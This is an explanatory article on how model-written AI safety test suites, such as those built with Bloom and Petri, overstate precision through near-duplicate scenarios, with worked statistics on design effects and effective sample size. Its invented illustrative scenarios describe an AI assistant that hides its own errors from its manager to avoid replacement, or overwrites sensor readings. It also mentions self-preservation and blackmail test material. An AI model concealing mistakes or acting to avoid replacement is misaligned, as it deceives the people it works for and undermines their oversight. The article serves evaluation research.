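# How many independent test cases a model-written scenario suite contains

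## Scenario suites and the rates computed from them

A scenario suite is a set of written test situations that researchers use to measure how often an AI system misbehaves. Each scenario gives the system a role, instructions and often some tools, along with an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deceiving a user or resisting shutdown. Researchers run the system through every scenario, judge each run, and publish the share of runs in which it misbehaved. Because writing scenarios by hand is slow, many researchers now have a language model write them.

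A larger suite makes the published rate look more precise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of a suite's 2,000 scenarios. A report would usually give a misbehavior rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of 8.7% to 11.3%. But suppose the scenarios come from 40 templates, and the language model that wrote them made 50 versions of each by changing names, wording and small details. A model that misbehaves in one version of a template will often misbehave in the others. The 2,000 results then carry less information than 2,000 unrelated results, and an interval that accounted for this could be several times wider than the published one. These numbers are invented, but existing tools do build suites from templates in this way.

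### How a language model writes a suite

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe one such tool, Bloom, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in December 2025. They built it because tests written by hand take a lot of time and effort and tend to be few and small. SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, has 17 environments, and DarkBench uses 110 prompts to look for bias toward particular AI companies. With Bloom, they produced suites for four behaviors and 16 models in a few days.

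A researcher starts Bloom with a seed, which is a configuration file holding a description of the behavior, optional example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. For self-preservation, one of the four behaviors, the description covers actions by which a system protects its functioning, existence or goals, often by resisting shutdown. The example is a transcript about blackmail. Bloom then works through four stages:

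1. Understanding: a model reads the description and the examples and writes a detailed account of the behavior, how it comes about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the environment, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the tested model receives) and an example of how the behavior might show itself.
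3. Rollout: another model acts out each scenario with the tested model. It writes the opening message, plays the user and invents the responses of any tools, and it stops when the behavior has appeared or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. Judgment: a judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. A further model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole suite.

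The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more out of 10. For example, using suites of 100 rollouts, Anthropic reports a rate of 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 on self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favor itself when it should judge neutrally. A rollout that scores 7 counts the same as one that scores 10, while one that scores 6 doesn't count. The cutoff also makes the rate depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and found that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked them much as the human labelers did (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order), with the best agreement at the top and bottom of the scale. Error bars computed from the number of scenarios don't account for the judge's mistakes.

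Bloom's seed includes a diversity setting that bears directly on how many independent cases a suite contains. A value of 0.2 for a suite of 50 means that the ideation model writes ten distinct base scenarios and then four variations of each, which gives ten groups of five. If the setting is the ratio of base scenarios to all scenarios, the suite of 2,000 built from 40 templates has a diversity of 0.02. Gupta and colleagues generated a 50-rollout suite at each of six settings and found that the meta-judge's rating of diversity, on a scale of 1 to 10, followed the setting closely. They also found that versions of the same base scenario score most alike when the behavior appears nearly always or nearly never.

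Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its tool for broader and more exploratory audits, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the researcher chooses a number of base scenarios and a list of named variations. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 evaluations, since the originals count too. The "noise" variation changes the user's name, an inconsequential detail or the name of a tool, while "emotional pressure" adds urgency or distress to the user's request. A new name should hardly affect whether the model misbehaves, but pressure well might. If a paper reports only "15 evaluations", readers can't tell that there were five base scenarios or what kind of change produced the other ten.

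### Scenario, template, variant, rollout

In an invented case that illustrates how these terms fit together, the tested model is the bookkeeping assistant of a small haulage firm, Harrow Freight. Its instructions are to reconcile the March invoices and report every discrepancy to the finance manager, Joan Pratt. It can read files and send email. It reads in a memo that the firm will replace it on Friday if the books contain one more error. It then finds an error that it made in February. The misbehavior under test is correcting the entry without telling Pratt.

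In a second scenario, the firm sells dental supplies, the manager is Owen Marsh, the invoices are from September, and the replacement is due on Monday. In a third, the firm runs garden centers, the threat comes in an email thread instead of a memo, and the email tool has a different name.

Each of these three texts is a scenario, meaning a complete written situation that a researcher could run on its own. They are also variants of one template, in which an assistant threatened with replacement discovers its own mistake and can hide it. The template may never have been written down, and may exist only as the pattern the three texts share. The suite is the full set of scenarios behind one published rate, in this case perhaps these three and 1,997 others.

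A rollout is one run of the tested model through one scenario. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may confess to Pratt in one rollout and conceal the error in the next. Five rollouts of the Harrow Freight scenario can therefore give different results, but they still test only one scenario. Petri Bloom calls such repeated runs epochs and by default averages them into a single score for the scenario. The nominal sample size (n) is the number a reader gets by counting. The suite of 2,000 has one rollout per scenario, so n is 2,000 whether the reader counts scenarios or rollouts.

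### The binomial standard error

The standard error of a rate measures how much the rate would typically change if researchers repeated the evaluation with new scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The observed score is an estimate of the quantity of interest, the model's average score over that population.

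For misbehavior, let p be the rate in the population, and record each scenario as 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not. A single result has mean p. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, the mean of the squared result is also p, so the variance of one result is p − p², or p(1 − p). Adding up n independent results adds their variances, which gives np(1 − p). Turning the sum into an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

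SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the observed rate stands in for it. With a rate of 0.1 and n = 2,000:

SE = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) = √0.000045 ≈ 0.0067

The standard error is 0.67 percentage points. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many. With 500 scenarios, it would have been 1.34 points.

This relation is a reasonable guide to how much work a given precision takes when people write the suite by hand, but it can mislead badly when a model writes it. A researcher who asks for 200 variants of each of the 40 templates instead of 50 now has 8,000 scenarios and a standard error of 0.34 points, but no new situations. By the same arithmetic, enough variants of a single template would bring the standard error arbitrarily close to zero.

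### What independence means

The derivation uses independence only at the step where it adds the variances. Two results are independent if, once the overall rate is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The Harrow Freight and dental supplier results are not independent, because anyone who has seen the model conceal its error from Joan Pratt should raise their estimate that it will conceal the same error from Owen Marsh.

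The variance of a sum of results has an extra term for every related pair, which is positive if the two results tend to agree. The suite of 2,000 scenarios contains 49,000 pairs that share a template (1,225 in each of the 40 groups), and the binomial formula omits the extra term for all of them.

Scenarios can be independent even if some tempt the model much more than others. The formula still holds for a suite that mixes situations in which the model almost always misbehaves with others in which it almost never does, provided that the researcher draws each scenario separately from the population. Scenarios drawn in related groups are not independent. Miller writes that the simple formula gives the wrong standard error for capability tests with such groups. For example, reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions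 but only 250 separate problems, because it repeats each one in several languages.

We can't tell from the count of 200 misbehaviors whether the grouping matters. The model might have misbehaved in five of the 50 variants of every template, or in all 50 variants of four templates and in none of the other 1,800 scenarios. In both cases the rate is 10% and the formula gives 0.67 points. In the second case, though, the result depends on four situations, and the rate would have been noticeably different if the generator had produced three or five such situations.

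### Intervals and coverage

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. By the central limit theorem, an average over many independent results closely follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual results. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. For the suite of 2,000, the interval is 10% ± 1.3 points, which is the published 8.7% to 11.3%.

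The 95% describes the procedure for computing intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This is commonly misread as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 8.7% and 11.3%. Calculating the probability that the true rate lies in a particular interval requires a different method, which starts from a prior assumption about the rate. The 95% also doesn't apply to the result of a second suite, which has its own sampling error. *On variation and uncertainty* puts the chance that the second result falls inside the first interval at about 83%.

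With a model-written suite, a researcher can actually repeat the draw. Unless the researcher fixes the prompts, Bloom writes a new set of scenarios each time it runs, even from the same seed, which is why Anthropic asks users to cite the seed along with any result.

Coverage is the share of such repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. If a method's 95% intervals have only 80% coverage, they are too narrow. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, so statisticians usually do it by simulation. Bowyer and colleagues picked 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 artificial test results for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. For small samples, they recommend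 alternatives such as the Wilson score interval, which stays accurate at those sizes.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for tests with thousands of questions, and for the suite of 2,000 the Wilson method gives nearly the same interval, 8.8% to 11.4%. But these simulations generated independent results, so they don't show that the usual interval is reliable for a suite whose results are dependent. The Wilson method also assumes independence, so switching to it would not correct the problem.

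As an extreme case, suppose that the true rate is exactly 10% and that the model misbehaves in either all 50 variants of a template or none of them. The rate in any one suite then depends only on how many of its 40 templates trigger the misbehavior. Three give 7.5%, four give 10% and five give 12.5%. The usual 95% interval includes the true 10% only when the number is exactly four. This happens in about 21% of random draws of 40 templates, so the interval's coverage is about 21%. Coverage gets closer to 95% as the variants agree less.

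## Near-duplicate scenarios: what they are and why models write them

Two scenarios are near-duplicates if their texts differ but we learn little more about the model's behavior from running both than from running one. Variants of one template are often near-duplicates. Scenarios in a suite can repeat each other in several ways, most of which are hard to spot when reading 2,000 texts.

### Five kinds of repetition

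Take the Harrow Freight scenario, in which a bookkeeping assistant under threat of replacement finds its own error. A suite can repeat it in five ways:

1. Identical text. The generator writes the scenario twice, word for word. Running both copies is the same as running one copy twice.
2. Reworded text. The firm is still Harrow Freight and the manager is still Joan Pratt, but the instructions now ask the assistant to check the March bills against the ledger.
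3. The same skeleton with new names. The dental supplier scenario keeps the memo, the threat and the chance to correct the error silently.
4. A different story with the same temptation and way out. An assistant runs the irrigation at a vineyard. It reads in the growers' group chat that they will return to hand-operated valves if another row of vines dries out. It then discovers that it left a valve shut overnight, and it can overwrite the moisture readings.
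5. Repeated rollouts of one scenario. The researcher runs the Harrow Freight scenario five times and counts five results.

A search for exact copies finds only the identical text. Software that compares wording or meaning will usually catch the reworded version and often the dental supplier scenario, but it will probably miss the vineyard scenario. Comparing texts can't reveal repeated rollouts, because they all use the same text.

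Some test builders already check for more than similar wording. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents reason about rules, has human reviewers remove cases that share a setup and a reasoning pattern and differ only superficially. They keep cases that apply related rules but call for different evidence or a different decision process. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for improving a model's alignment from a written specification, tries to avoid near-duplicates during generation. Its generator first plans contrasts in behavior and then sets them in one of 12 domains, so that the scenarios differ in the decision the model faces as well as the setting.

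### Whether one response predicts another

Two scenarios are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other, so similar text suggests that they are near-duplicates but doesn't prove it.

Let p be the overall misbehavior rate, and let q be the chance that the model misbehaves in a scenario given that it misbehaved in a related one, such as another variant of the same template. The model misbehaves in both with probability pq, compared with p² if the two results were independent. The covariance of the two results is therefore pq − p² = p(q − p). The binomial formula for the variance of the misbehavior count omits twice this covariance for each related pair.

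Suppose p is 0.1, so the variance of a single result is 0.09. If q is also 0.1, the covariance is zero and the two scenarios are independent. If q is 0.6, the covariance is 0.05. If q is 1, the covariance is 0.09, equal to the variance, and the second scenario adds nothing.

This calculation doesn't use the scenarios' texts, so two scenarios can be near-duplicates for one tested model and not for another. If a model hides errors whenever it faces replacement, the haulage firm and the dental supplier are nearly the same test. They could be quite different tests for a model that reacts to the tone of the memo or the size of the sums. For the same reason, a researcher can't calculate q before running the suite. A researcher who groups scenarios by template is predicting which results will agree, and the results can prove that prediction wrong.

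Educational testing has a similar check, a statistic called Q3, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies to AI benchmarks. For each pair of questions, Q3 measures whether test-takers who did better than their overall ability would predict on one question also did so on the other. About 1% of pairs exceeded a common threshold for dependence (0.20) in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 0.2% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper attributes these dependent pairs to shared templates or topics, which is plausible but a guess.

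Even a 1% share of related pairs can matter, because the share is a poor guide to how much those pairs distort the results. In the suite of 2,000, only about 2.5% of all possible pairs share a template, and that can be enough to make the published interval several times too narrow. Q3 also describes agreement across many test-takers, while a misbehavior rate usually describes one model, so these percentages don't carry over directly, though the general approach does. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) uses such leftover correlations to check a language model's ratings of how similar test questions are, treating the responses as the standard.

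### Two hard cases

Two versions of the Harrow Freight scenario could be identical except that one adds the sentence "Joan Pratt reads the change log every evening." Any filter based on similarity would discard one of them. But if the model conceals the error without this sentence and reports it with the sentence, the pair shows that concealment may depend on whether anyone will look, which neither scenario shows alone.

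This doesn't make them two independent cases either. If the sentence has the same effect across templates, misbehavior in one version predicts good behavior in the other. With p at 0.1 and q at 0, the covariance is −0.01, and the pair gives a slightly more precise estimate of the rate than two unrelated scenarios would. But a single pair can't show that the sentence matters. At a rate of 10%, two unrelated scenarios get opposite results 18% of the time, and even two rollouts of the same text can differ. To find out, a researcher would have to run both versions many times or add the sentence to many templates.

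The vineyard scenario is the opposite case. It has no invoices, finance manager or memo, so a text comparison would rate it as unrelated to Harrow Freight. But suppose the model also overwrites the moisture readings, and for the same reason: admitting the mistake would end its deployment, and it sees a way to hide it. Then anyone who has seen the first result should expect the second, and the two scenarios count for less than two independent cases.

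It is hard to establish that the model misbehaved for the same reason in both scenarios. The model's own explanation is weak evidence. A better test is to remove the threat of replacement from both scenarios. If the model now reports both mistakes, the threat was probably the common cause. If it still alters the books but no longer alters the readings, the two scenarios had only the outcome in common. Matching outcomes also mean little when the model misbehaves nearly everywhere, since p is then already high and q can hardly exceed it. They would also mean little if every scenario in the suite offered this one temptation, because the shared reason would then show up in the overall rate and not as dependence between particular pairs.

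### How often generators repeat themselves

Most of the measurements concern short stories, and one of the most striking concerns exam questions. Safety scenarios are a different kind of text, and models write them from a much longer brief. The measurements show what language models tend to do when asked for many items of one kind, but we can't use them to estimate how many independent cases a safety suite contains.

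In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up," a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and collected 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

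To measure such echoes more generally, Xu and colleagues compared stories by people with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings, using 50 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. They cut each story into short segments, had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and asked GPT-4 whether the segment's events appeared in them. The more often the events appeared, the lower the segment's uniqueness score. Human stories scored well above those of either model. The two models also tended to write similar events. When Xu and colleagues scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of its own, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and human writers was more than 6 points. Adding a second generator may therefore produce fewer new situations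 than a researcher expects.

These echoes are hard to see in any single text. A reader might find one continuation original and notice the pattern only after ten or twenty, so reviewers who approve scenarios one at a time can miss it. Simple text comparisons don't help much either. Four people judged whether the two plot segments in each of 20 pairs contained the same events. GPT-4 ranked the pairs much as the people did (a rank correlation of 0.85). Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gave a correlation of only 0.50, and a measure based on word sequences gave 0.23. The sample is small, but the differences are large.

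More recent models also repeat themselves. Hamilton and Mimno (2026, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*) collected 20,000 stories by sending five one-line requests, such as "Write a story," 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

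The requests gave the models no direction, which probably produces the most repetition, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts. Stories that share a word can also have different plots, since a lighthouse can be the setting for a murder or a wedding.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole narratives. They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, along with human-written stories for them, and had each of ten models write two stories per prompt. Each comparison asked which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story for the same prompt. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was judged closer 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When people wrote the reference and one candidate, the human candidate was judged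 closer only 30.8% of the time, so a model's story was usually closer to a human story than another human story was.

An automated method made most of these judgments. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of judgments in a sample of 100 comparisons, and the two groups of annotators agreed with each other on 86%. The similarity percentages show that a model's stories resemble one another more than people's stories do, but not how many distinct plots the model has.

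Names are the easiest part of a scenario to vary, but varying them achieves little. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models and tested eight ways of handling character names. With no intervention, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning a model's 20 most frequent names reduced repetition, but the models repeated other names instead, and Gemma, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times.

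In the most effective method, the model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names, while a program kept a running count and rejected names that had already become too common. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The similarity between whole stories barely changed, however, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that the plots became more varied. A suite treated the same way might have 50 differently named finance managers in 50 variants of one template, which would make it look more diverse without adding independent cases.

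*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) is the study closest to how researchers generate a suite. Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 200 batches of five ideas, one batch per request. Each request started from a blank context, so the model could not see its earlier answers. They compared the ideas from the last 50 batches with those from the first 50. They counted a late idea as a near-duplicate if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any early idea was above 0.85, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

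By this measure, 34% of late exam questions in introductory biology and computer science were near-duplicates of early ones. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Lingo and Chhajer suggest that exam questions have a narrower range of natural topics. A brief for 2,000 scenarios about self-preservation is narrow too, so safety suites may also contain many near-duplicates, but we can't infer the rate from these results.

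The exact percentages are uncertain. The exam figure comes from a single run. Three runs of the packaging task averaged 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. When Lingo and Chhajer compared the packaging ideas using a different embedding model, the figure for one run fell from 4% to 0.8%. They also note that two ideas can have similar embeddings but serve different functions, or the reverse, as in the two hard cases.

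### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer's remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, changes the generation process instead of filtering a finished set. It has three parts:

- Verbalized tail sampling. The model estimates, for each idea, how likely another language model would be to produce it from the same request. The program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more. A "smart water bottle" with an estimate of 0.45 goes, while a shipping container with walls of compressed farm waste, at 0.03, stays.
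- Semantic memory. The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85. This catches an "intelligent hydration vessel" as a repeat of the smart water bottle, though the two phrases have few words in common.
- Adaptive prompt evolution. Before each batch, the program rewrites the request. It lists the ten latest ideas and five from the most crowded areas as things to avoid, and it shows how many ideas each category has. It also adds one of four rotating instructions, such as to fill the emptiest categories, to reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, or to imagine how someone from an unrelated industry would approach the problem.

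With all three parts in place, the share of late near-duplicates fell to zero in all three domains, and the program still accepted between 919 and 972 of the 1,000 ideas in each. The zero is less impressive because the memory rejects ideas at the same threshold of 0.85 that defines a near-duplicate, so no near-duplicate could enter the final set. Every method that included the memory scored zero, with or without the other two parts.

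The rejection rates are better evidence because they measure repetition before the memory filtered it out. On exam questions, the memory rejected 15.5% of the ideas when the request stayed fixed and 8.1% when the program rewrote it for each batch. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and packaging ideas, the rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. With GPT-5-mini and packaging ideas, where there was little repetition to begin with, it fell only from 5.7% to 5.0%. So rewriting the request made the models repeat themselves less, at least where repetition was common.

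The support for filtering out obvious ideas is weaker. When the model wrote packaging ideas without being asked for unusual ones, 852 of the 1,000 had estimates of 0.10 or more. When the request asked for ideas below 0.10, almost none had estimates that high. The model may have written less obvious ideas, or it may just have reported lower numbers. In an independent check, the estimates were only weakly correlated (−0.065) with an idea's distance from the average idea, which measures how typical it is.

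Lingo and Chhajer also counted groups of related ideas, using an algorithm that finds dense regions among the embeddings. Their method produced 17 or 18 groups in each of three runs, compared with 2, 14 and 17 for plain generation. This suggests that their method produces a broad range of ideas more reliably, but the count depends on the minimum group size. With a minimum of three ideas instead of five, plain generation produced more groups.

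For a safety suite, rewriting the request is probably the most useful of the three parts, because the new request can specify a different temptation as easily as a different industry. None of the parts varies the temptation automatically. A memory built on embeddings would accept the vineyard scenario after the Harrow Freight one, and an instruction to borrow from an unrelated industry might have produced the vineyard scenario.

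### Why generators repeat themselves

Lingo and Chhajer attribute the repetition to missing memory. The model can't see what it wrote in earlier requests, so it can't avoid repeating it and keeps returning to its most likely answers. This must be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain how often repeats occur, which depends on the size of the pool of plots the model draws from. Separate requests are like draws from that pool with replacement. If a generator chose evenly among 10,000 plots, 2,000 separate requests would yield about 1,810 different ones. If it had only 40 plots, the same requests would yield at most 40.

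Showing a model earlier outputs is a direct test, and the results are mixed. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories, showed them all the earlier stories for the prompt, and asked for a story as different as possible. The models' stories became somewhat less similar to others by the same model but remained much closer to each other than to human stories. Lingo and Chhajer's rewritten requests worked better, but they included concrete directions and category counts as well as past ideas, so we can't credit the improvement to the past ideas alone. The two studies also measured different things, and avoiding a near-copy of an earlier idea is much easier than telling a story with a different kind of plot.

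The other explanation is post-training, in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. They usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to produce answers that people or other models prefer, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning. If raters tend to prefer familiar answers, this second step would push the model toward a few safe choices. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarize several earlier studies that support this account. One of them, by Kirk and colleagues, found less diverse output after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised fine-tuning.

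Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the lighthouse stories in the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes. The 11 words were rare in the web text the model first trained on. They were more common in the 78,958 post-training stories, but only 3,053 of those, about 4%, contained any of the words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Even so, the name Elias was about 46 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the post-training stories.

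Something in post-training therefore seems to amplify a small part of the data, but Hamilton and Mimno don't establish what. They speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories. The rising share across stages is only a correlation, because nobody in the study trained a model without the lighthouse stories to see whether Elias would disappear.

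Thennal D K and Hatzel compared versions of a small OLMo model saved after each stage of post-training. The version saved after supervised fine-tuning had the lowest self-similarity of all the models (62.6%), and it was the only one that became clearly more varied when they raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random. This fits the idea that preference training causes most of the narrowing. But the comparison can't show the effect of post-training as a whole, because they left out the version from before post-training, which didn't write coherent stories. They also cite two studies in which post-training increased diversity or novelty.

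*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further fine-tuning can correct the imbalance in either direction. Mode collapse is the usual term for a model's output concentrating on a few typical answers. A generator therefore won't necessarily repeat itself. The evidence that preference training causes repetition is fairly good, but it comes mostly from fiction and question answering, so a researcher has to measure how much a particular generator repeats itself on a particular brief.

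### Measurements on safety tests

Fewer studies measure near-duplicates directly in safety material, and those that do mostly compare texts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds far more near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, than in GSM8K.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private information, reports a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.42 among its 160 model-written scenarios. The mean was 0.66 within the same sector and 0.39 between sectors. The paper concludes that there is little redundancy, but an average over all pairs is a weak test of that. If 40 of the scenarios were exact copies of 40 others, the copied pairs would make up only 0.3% of the 12,720 pairs and would barely change the average. The comparison also used a summary of each scenario (its sector, goal, roles and objectives), so it can show that the scenarios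 cover different topics but not that they present the model with different decisions.

Other projects build in a safeguard against repetition. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents take actions that the user didn't ask for, warns that near-duplicates make a suite appear to cover more without producing distinct trajectories (sequences of actions by the agent). Its generator therefore rejects candidates that are too close to existing scenarios. Differences in what the agent does are the right concern for error bars, but the generator compares scenarios before any agent has run them.

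*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a generator with a memory of approved scenarios, much like Lingo and Chhajer's. When a draft is too similar to one of them, the memory suggests an application area that the suite hasn't used yet, such as financial trading or content moderation. This guards against setting every scenario in, say, an accounting department. But the generator can follow the suggestion by moving the same temptation to a trading desk, and the new scenario would pass the check.

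*The Shadow Self* (2026), which looks for misaligned values in AI agents, filters its scenarios by comparing only their backgrounds. When two backgrounds are too similar, it keeps one scenario at random and drops the other. This filter would get both hard cases wrong. It would drop one of the two Harrow Freight versions if the sentence about the change log were part of the background, and it would keep both Harrow Freight and the vineyard.

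Comparing the model's behavior across related scenarios would be more informative. Bloom's developers came close to this when they compared scores across versions of the same base scenario. But much of the agreement they found at very high and very low rates of misbehavior would also appear between unrelated scenarios. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time, two unrelated scenarios will get the same result about 96% of the time, because both will usually show no misbehavior. Raw agreement between variants therefore overstates how closely related they are, and a useful measure has to compare it with the agreement expected from unrelated scenarios.

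## Effective sample size and the design effect

A correlation measures how much more often two results agree than chance would predict. For two yes/no results with the same rate p, it is their covariance, p(q − p), divided by the variance of a single result. Here q is again the chance that the model misbehaves in one scenario given that it misbehaved in the other. The correlation is therefore

p(q − p) / p(1 − p) = (q − p) / (1 − p)

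Suppose p is the probability that a model misbehaves in a scenario, and q is that probability given that it misbehaved in a related scenario. The correlation between the two results is 0 when q equals p, even if the results usually match because misbehavior is rare. It is 1 when misbehavior in one scenario guarantees misbehavior in the other. If p is 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 means that q is 0.55, so seeing misbehavior in one scenario raises the estimate for the other from 10% to 55%.

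The effective sample size of a suite is the number of independent scenarios that would give the same precision. We can calculate it from the correlations.

### The variance of a mean of correlated results

A suite has n scenarios, each scored 1 for misbehavior or 0 otherwise. Before the generator writes them, all the scenarios have the same chance p of producing misbehavior, so it is reasonable to assume that every result has the same variance v = p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 10%.

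1. The variance of the sum of the results is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, including the pairs that match a result with itself.
2. Each covariance is v times the correlation of the pair, and a result has a correlation of 1 with itself. If S is the sum of all n² correlations, the variance of the sum is vS.
3. The misbehavior rate is the sum divided by n, so its variance is vS/n².
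4. A suite of independent scenarios would have a variance of v divided by their number. Setting v/n_eff equal to vS/n² and solving gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n² / S

If the results are independent, only the n correlations of results with themselves are nonzero, so S is n and the effective sample size is n. If all the results always agree, S is n² and the effective sample size is 1.

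The effective sample size can also exceed n. In the pair of Harrow Freight scenarios that differ only in the sentence about the change log, p was 0.1 and q was 0, which gives a correlation of −0.11. S is then 1 + 1 − 0.11 − 0.11 = 1.78, and the two scenarios are equivalent to 4/1.78 = 2.25 independent ones.

Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the effective sample size depends only on the average correlation, so some pairs may be closely related and others unrelated. If r is the mean correlation over all pairs of different scenarios, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). If the 2.5% of pairs that share a template in the suite of 2,000 have a correlation of 0.5 and all others have none, r is about 0.012. Even that small correlation makes the denominator about 25.5, so the suite is equivalent to about 78 independent cases.

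In Markov chain simulation, where each simulated value depends on the one before it, "effective sample size" means the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the chain does. For weighted samples, it usually means the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which measures the precision lost when some observations count more than others.

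### Kish's design effect

Suppose the suite has K templates with m variants each, so n = Km. Two variants of the same template have correlation ρ, called the intraclass correlation, and scenarios from different templates are uncorrelated.

Each scenario contributes a correlation of 1 with itself, ρ with each of the m − 1 other variants of its template, and 0 with everything else. That makes 1 + (m − 1)ρ per scenario, and S is n times as much. Putting this into n²/S gives

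n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect, which Leslie Kish made standard in survey research with his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Researchers need it because members of a household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five people at one address gives them less information than interviewing five people at five addresses. The design effect multiplies the variance of the estimated rate, so its square root multiplies the standard error.

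For the suite of 2,000, m is 50. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. Its square root is 5.05, which raises the standard error from 0.67 to 3.39 points. The 95% interval becomes 3.4% to 16.6% instead of 8.7% to 11.3%. Other values of ρ give the following results:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 8.7% to 11.3% |
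| 0.04 | 3.0 | 676 | 1.15 | 7.7% to 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 339 | 1.63 | 6.8% to 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 78 | 3.39 | 3.4% to 16.6% |
| 0.74 | 37.3 | 54 | 4.09 | 2.0% to 18.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 4.74 | 0.7% to 19.3% |

The values 0.04 and 0.74 are close to those Qiu (2026) measured in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* for coding tasks from one repository and variants of one math template, respectively.

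Even a correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, cuts the suite's effective size to about a sixth of its nominal size, because each scenario is grouped with 49 others. The loss is smaller with smaller groups. For ρ = 0.1, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates design effects of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25.

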